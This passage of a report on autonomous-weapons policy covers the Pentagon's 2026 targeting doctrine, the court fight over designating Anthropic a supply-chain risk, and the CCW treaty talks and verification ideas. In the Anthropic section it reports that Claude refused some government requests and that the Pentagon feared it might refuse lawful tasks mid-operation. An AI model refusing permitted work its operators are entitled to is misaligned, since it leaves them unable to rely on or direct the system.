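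Clearer categories would help more with weapons that fire without confirmation. They could settle whether a drone sent to attack one formation of tanks may still attack those tanks once they scatter, or how far from a ship a defence still counts as local. Both changes could go into the same update, since they solve different problems.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military also has a joint doctrine on targeting, which sets out how its forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

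According to Bloomberg, the doctrine has a new chapter on the future, which says that in current systems a human starts each action. The chapter expects a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Another new section covers reducing harm to civilians.

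A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". These statements are consistent with the chapter if the official was describing current practice and the chapter a possible future. The chapter says only that forces "may" need such systems, and doctrine does not approve weapons. A drone that started attacks by itself would still need the senior review unless it was exempt.

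The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Phalanx's automatic mode. It may be literally true if the Pentagon doesn't consider the gun's fixed rules to be AI, or if the "critical" decision was to switch the gun to automatic. But if switching on a weapon counts as the critical decision, a human would also be "in the loop" for a drone that somebody launched to search a district for trucks. The statement is therefore less informative than the directive, which at least distinguishes selecting a target from switching on a weapon.

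The doctrine's appeal to speed is strongest for supersonic sea-skimmers and saturation attacks, but many supervised defences against those already skip the senior review.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon's two assurances in the doctrine story, that humans decide and that AI doesn't select targets, were also at issue in a dispute over its contract with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass domestic surveillance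 or fully autonomous weapons.

PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Anthropic argued that the best current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. The Pentagon worried that a commander could not be certain Claude would do a lawful task when needed. According to the court record, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had developed a version for national security work, but it kept the two restrictions.

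The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This could be taken to mean that the Pentagon would lose little by accepting the restrictions, or that Anthropic had little to fear from dropping them. Neither side was satisfied because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, so "all lawful purposes" includes them, and the Pentagon could change its intentions without breaking the contract.

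The America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government, arguing that elected leaders and those who answer to them should decide how the country fights. In its view, a company may decline military business but should not become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. The case for Anthropic is that a maker knows its model's weaknesses and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a job it cannot do reliably. A manufacturer of radar parts could warn against using them in a missile for the same reason. However, the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a task halfway through an operation, which a radar part would not do.

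On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to an April order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
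|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| August | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Lin held one designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

In April the appeals judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, and decided that the balance favoured the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

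The later rulings differ largely because they concern different laws. The law Judge Lin considered defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. She found that the government had acted because it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that it had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation, and does not require a bad motive.

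Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its speech.

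Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her point is serious because a buyer can plan around a known limit but not hidden sabotage. The majority answered that a known restriction can still stop a system from working in an emergency. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and Lin's ruling remained in effect.

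The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that restricts the use of its AI models in autonomous weapons. A weapon built with another company's model would still have to meet Directive 3000.09. Neither court decided whether current models are reliable enough to choose targets, or whether the United States should use them in autonomous weapons.

NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy in June, while the case was still before the appeals court. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

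Yet OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes this from a statement of principles that OpenAI published in July. If this is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI very similar to one it had refused from Anthropic. The wording or enforcement may differ. The appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model itself, whereas a contract term alone cannot stop a system during an operation.

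### Faster approvals and fewer checks

Weapons that do not go through the senior review still undergo the ordinary safety and legal reviews. Hegseth shortened some of these for counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not change the rules on when forces may fire.

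Hegseth also wants commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable, since a base waiting for approval may have no defence against a real attack. The memo's rule on reusing earlier approvals is riskier for automatic weapons. If one service or agency has already cleared a system, its paperwork must be used to help speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. But the share of alarms that are false depends on the harmless traffic as well as the threat, so a turret that is safe at a desert base may be unsafe beside a civil airfield, even if the same model of drone attacks both. Reviewers can avoid clearing an unsafe system this way if they treat the busier airspace as a material change.

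The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and would have some of the powers of a separate military service. Directive 3000.09 makes the services, the special operations command and certain agencies responsible for testing their autonomous weapons and submitting them for review, but it does not list the new command. The command's weapons would still need approval, because the directive applies to the whole department, but the update should say who must submit them.

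Creating the command requires legislation, and the 2027 defence authorisation act was apparently still unfinished in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts that the act would support the command. The Pentagon's planners say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Democrats won both houses in November and will take over the defence committees in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so any bill left for the new Congress will start under different chairs.

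The independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves test plans for the largest programmes. It also decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size. The office now has fewer people to check a growing number of autonomous weapons, though no public evidence links the cut to a faulty one.

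In the October 2026 survey by the Government Accountability Office, four of the ten officials said the requirements for their projects were not in line with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not a binding instruction, so these officials had not necessarily broken a rule. They asked for more access to people who know the guidelines. The division that handles training on the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

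## What other states and treaty talks have agreed

The US directive binds only US forces. Governments that want rules that also bind their rivals have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols, separate agreements attached to the main treaty, cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, but no protocol deals with them specifically.

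The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block what the other 127 want. They still agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995. On landmines, however, states frustrated by the delay left the process and wrote the Ottawa Convention on their own. The United States never ratified it, but over time it stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

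### The review conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. The latest ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The instrument could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. A group of government experts will develop it and recommend its legal status, A News reports.

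*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker over the week. Løvold's outlet belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
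| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

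Russia, the United States and Israel did most to hold up the talks on autonomous weapons, mainly because they opposed a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

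The experts are now to produce an instrument, which is still a larger task than their previous ones. In 2021 the review conference asked them only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". Their next mandate, quoted in a United Nations document (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

The mandate's choice of verb also matters less than the consensus rule. Even if the parties had agreed to negotiate a binding protocol, Russia could still have blocked the finished text in 2028, and any state that disliked an adopted protocol could have declined to join it. But the experts now have to argue again about whether the aim is to write law, which a stronger mandate would have settled.

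Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). She said a binding instrument was still possible, and regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that states had missed an opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

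Nakamitsu is right that nobody ruled out a treaty, but its supporters can't get one under the CCW by 2028 unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

### How many states want a treaty

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The ICRC said 163 states backed that call, according to A News. The full Assembly had passed earlier resolutions by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, with 11 abstentions, and by 166 to 3 in 2024, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch. The 2024 resolution only set up consultations, because a few states, notably the United States, opposed a mandate for treaty talks. The 2026 resolution went further and had about as much support. No single state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly cannot oblige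 states to negotiate, and an "instrument" need not be binding.

Fewer states support more specific demands. About 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explained that campaigners wanted negotiations to finish within a year. According to Løvold, only a dozen states supported that deadline at the conference.

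### The text the experts produced

The experts adopted their draft by consensus in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft defines lethal autonomous weapon systems and affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their use complies with the law. It also lists accountability measures and ways to reduce risk, which depend on people being able to understand a weapon's likely effects.

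An earlier version of the definition, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers combinations of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In another United Nations transcript, recorded before the final text was adopted, in den Bosch said the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. A ship's gun built to stop missiles therefore appears to meet the definition, even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

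He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked out, not a class such as all trucks. This is close to the US distinction, and it is similarly unclear how it applies to a formation that scatters.

To get consensus, the group dropped several requirements that would have mattered for weapons authorised in advance. Brazil complained that the final text left out reliability, predictability and traceability (investigators' ability to reconstruct what a weapon did and why), which every earlier version had mentioned. Ireland regretted the loss of a requirement for legal reviews after a system is modified, which would have covered retrained classifiers. Norway had wanted a human to authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed a few delegations' last-minute changes.

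Before the text was adopted, Turkey's delegate said that control and human judgement do not require constant direct control over a weapon. She added that one paragraph of the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection. This is close to describing pre-authorised engagement. Other states do not have to accept Turkey's reading, but the wording about control is general enough to allow it.

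### The Red Cross proposal and three cases

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," ICRC official Cordula Droege said, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. The ICRC's 2021 position paper suggested that states could limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limit how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon operates. They could also keep such weapons away from civilians and ensure that a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

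| Weapon | Experts' text | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic gun, at sea | Covered, and usable if people exercise control and judgement | Allowed, with limits |
| A missile-defence battery near civil air routes | Covered, under the same general standard | Restricted, perhaps to times when the airspace is closed |
| A drone searching an area for vehicles | Covered, unless people picked the particular group | Banned if its effects are unpredictable, otherwise restricted |

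The gun is the easiest case because it fires at missiles, its range is short and a sailor can switch it off. The ICRC's restrictions would still matter if a captain let it fire automatically at small boats, since a fishing boat is not military by nature.

Under the experts' text, the battery's commander could argue that choosing narrow firing conditions was enough. But if a treaty allowed automatic fire only where no civilians were present, the commander would have to get the airspace closed first or have an operator approve each launch. The earlier base-rate calculation supports such a rule in a crisis, though a battery that waits for the airspace to be closed may fail to stop the first attack. The rule also would not have applied to the Iranian unit that shot down flight 752, because a person decided to fire.

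Whether the treaty would ban the drone depends on what "unpredictable" means. Its commander cannot know which vehicle it will attack, but if that made it unpredictable, the treaty would also ban the decades-old Harpy. If the commander only has to be able to predict the kind and likelihood of harm, the answer depends on how many harmless vehicles are in the area.

A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply, and it would protect surrendering soldiers even on a front line without civilians. But some weapons that would remain legal could also kill people who are surrendering. For example, a drone that targets a truck may kill the crew as they climb out with their hands up.

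### Why some governments resist

At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm done in war. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that takes. Such a rule would prohibit very little, because a state could decide that switching a weapon on was enough human control.

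India praised the experts' text as balanced and asked for enough time to keep deliberating. It argued that the technology is changing quickly, that rules should not hinder legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and that states face different security situations. Human Rights Watch named India, Russia, the United States and Israel as mainly responsible for blocking treaty talks in 2021. News reports on the 2026 conference do not list India among the main opponents.

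Israel said that the text did not prejudge the legal nature of any result and should not be read as doing so. It wanted the discussion to continue under the CCW but gave no detailed reasons there for opposing binding rules. Since Israel developed Harpy, Iron Dome and Trophy, strict rules would affect it more than most countries.

China has supported a narrow ban. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries that wanted new law, with the note "on use only", which would leave states free to develop and stockpile the weapons. In a position paper for the 2018 talks, China gave five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only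 weapons with all five, it covers none of the three in the table. A drone with no radio link cannot be stopped, but it searches for particular targets, and its classifier may stay fixed after training. Such a ban would also add little, because the existing rule of distinction already forbids a weapon that kills regardless of its target. In September 2026 China supported further rules under the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say what the rules should prohibit.

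The United Kingdom also asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a binding treaty. Since 2022 its policy has been that weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable, and it announced no change to this in its September statement. The British phrase, like the American one about appropriate human judgement, could cover a captain's order given hours before the shot.

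Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as supporters of a landmine ban did, and Løvold thinks they now have to. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons didn't join. South Africa wants negotiations but cautioned against moving them out of the CCW. States that negotiated elsewhere could agree on stricter rules, but a member's warship might have to give up its automatic mode while facing missiles from a non-member that kept one.

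### Checking whether a state keeps its word

A treaty would be hard to verify even if every state joined it. An inspector on a warship could confirm that its gun has an automatic mode, but could not tell how often the crew uses it. The crew could promise to keep the gun in manual, then switch it to automatic after the inspector left. A shot that an operator confirmed looks the same from outside as one that nobody confirmed. A software update could also add an automatic mode to a fleet of drones.

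Inspectors could check a weapon's capabilities more easily than how its crew uses it. But a ban based on capability would cover every ship's gun with an automatic setting, which few governments would accept. A rule about use would be more precise, but without access to records, nobody could tell whether a state was obeying it.

States also have a good reason not to show inspectors their software, because an enemy who learned the firing conditions could exploit them. Turkey stated for the record that the experts' text should not require states to share source code or training data.

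India and the United States proposed that states voluntarily share with each other how they follow the rules. The American delegate described this as a way to build confidence and transparency. Such sharing could help one navy learn from another's mistakes, but it would not reveal whether a state was lying about its compliance.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of sealed records, which could provide stronger evidence without making a weapon's settings public. The weapon would record each engagement, including its mode and the operator's actions. Software would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The state would give the hash to an international body at once and keep the record secret. If another country later disputed the attack, investigators could examine the record in private and check that it still produced the same hash.

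Inspectors could also open a random sample of records. If one engagement in ten lacked a required confirmation, checking 29 records would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. However, a hash shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards. A state could still omit an engagement or have software press the confirmation button. Omitting an engagement is riskier if the victims know they were attacked and can demand the record. A drone that flies without a link and destroys itself on impact leaves no record of its last minutes.

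Negotiators could choose rules whose violation other countries could detect. If a treaty allowed a battery to fire automatically only in closed airspace, other countries could check whether the airspace was closed, because airlines have to be told about closures. Breaches of limits on a drone's warhead or flight time would also leave physical evidence. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, which showed that no one could have steered it by radio, although finding an antenna would not have proved that anyone had used it.

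The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, and states have largely kept to it. They gave up little, because armies have many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. A navy that promised to have a person confirm every shot could lose a ship by keeping that promise, so it would have more reason to cheat and to suspect its rivals of cheating. A ban on drones that hunt people might be easier to sustain, since a crew could obey it and still stop a missile.
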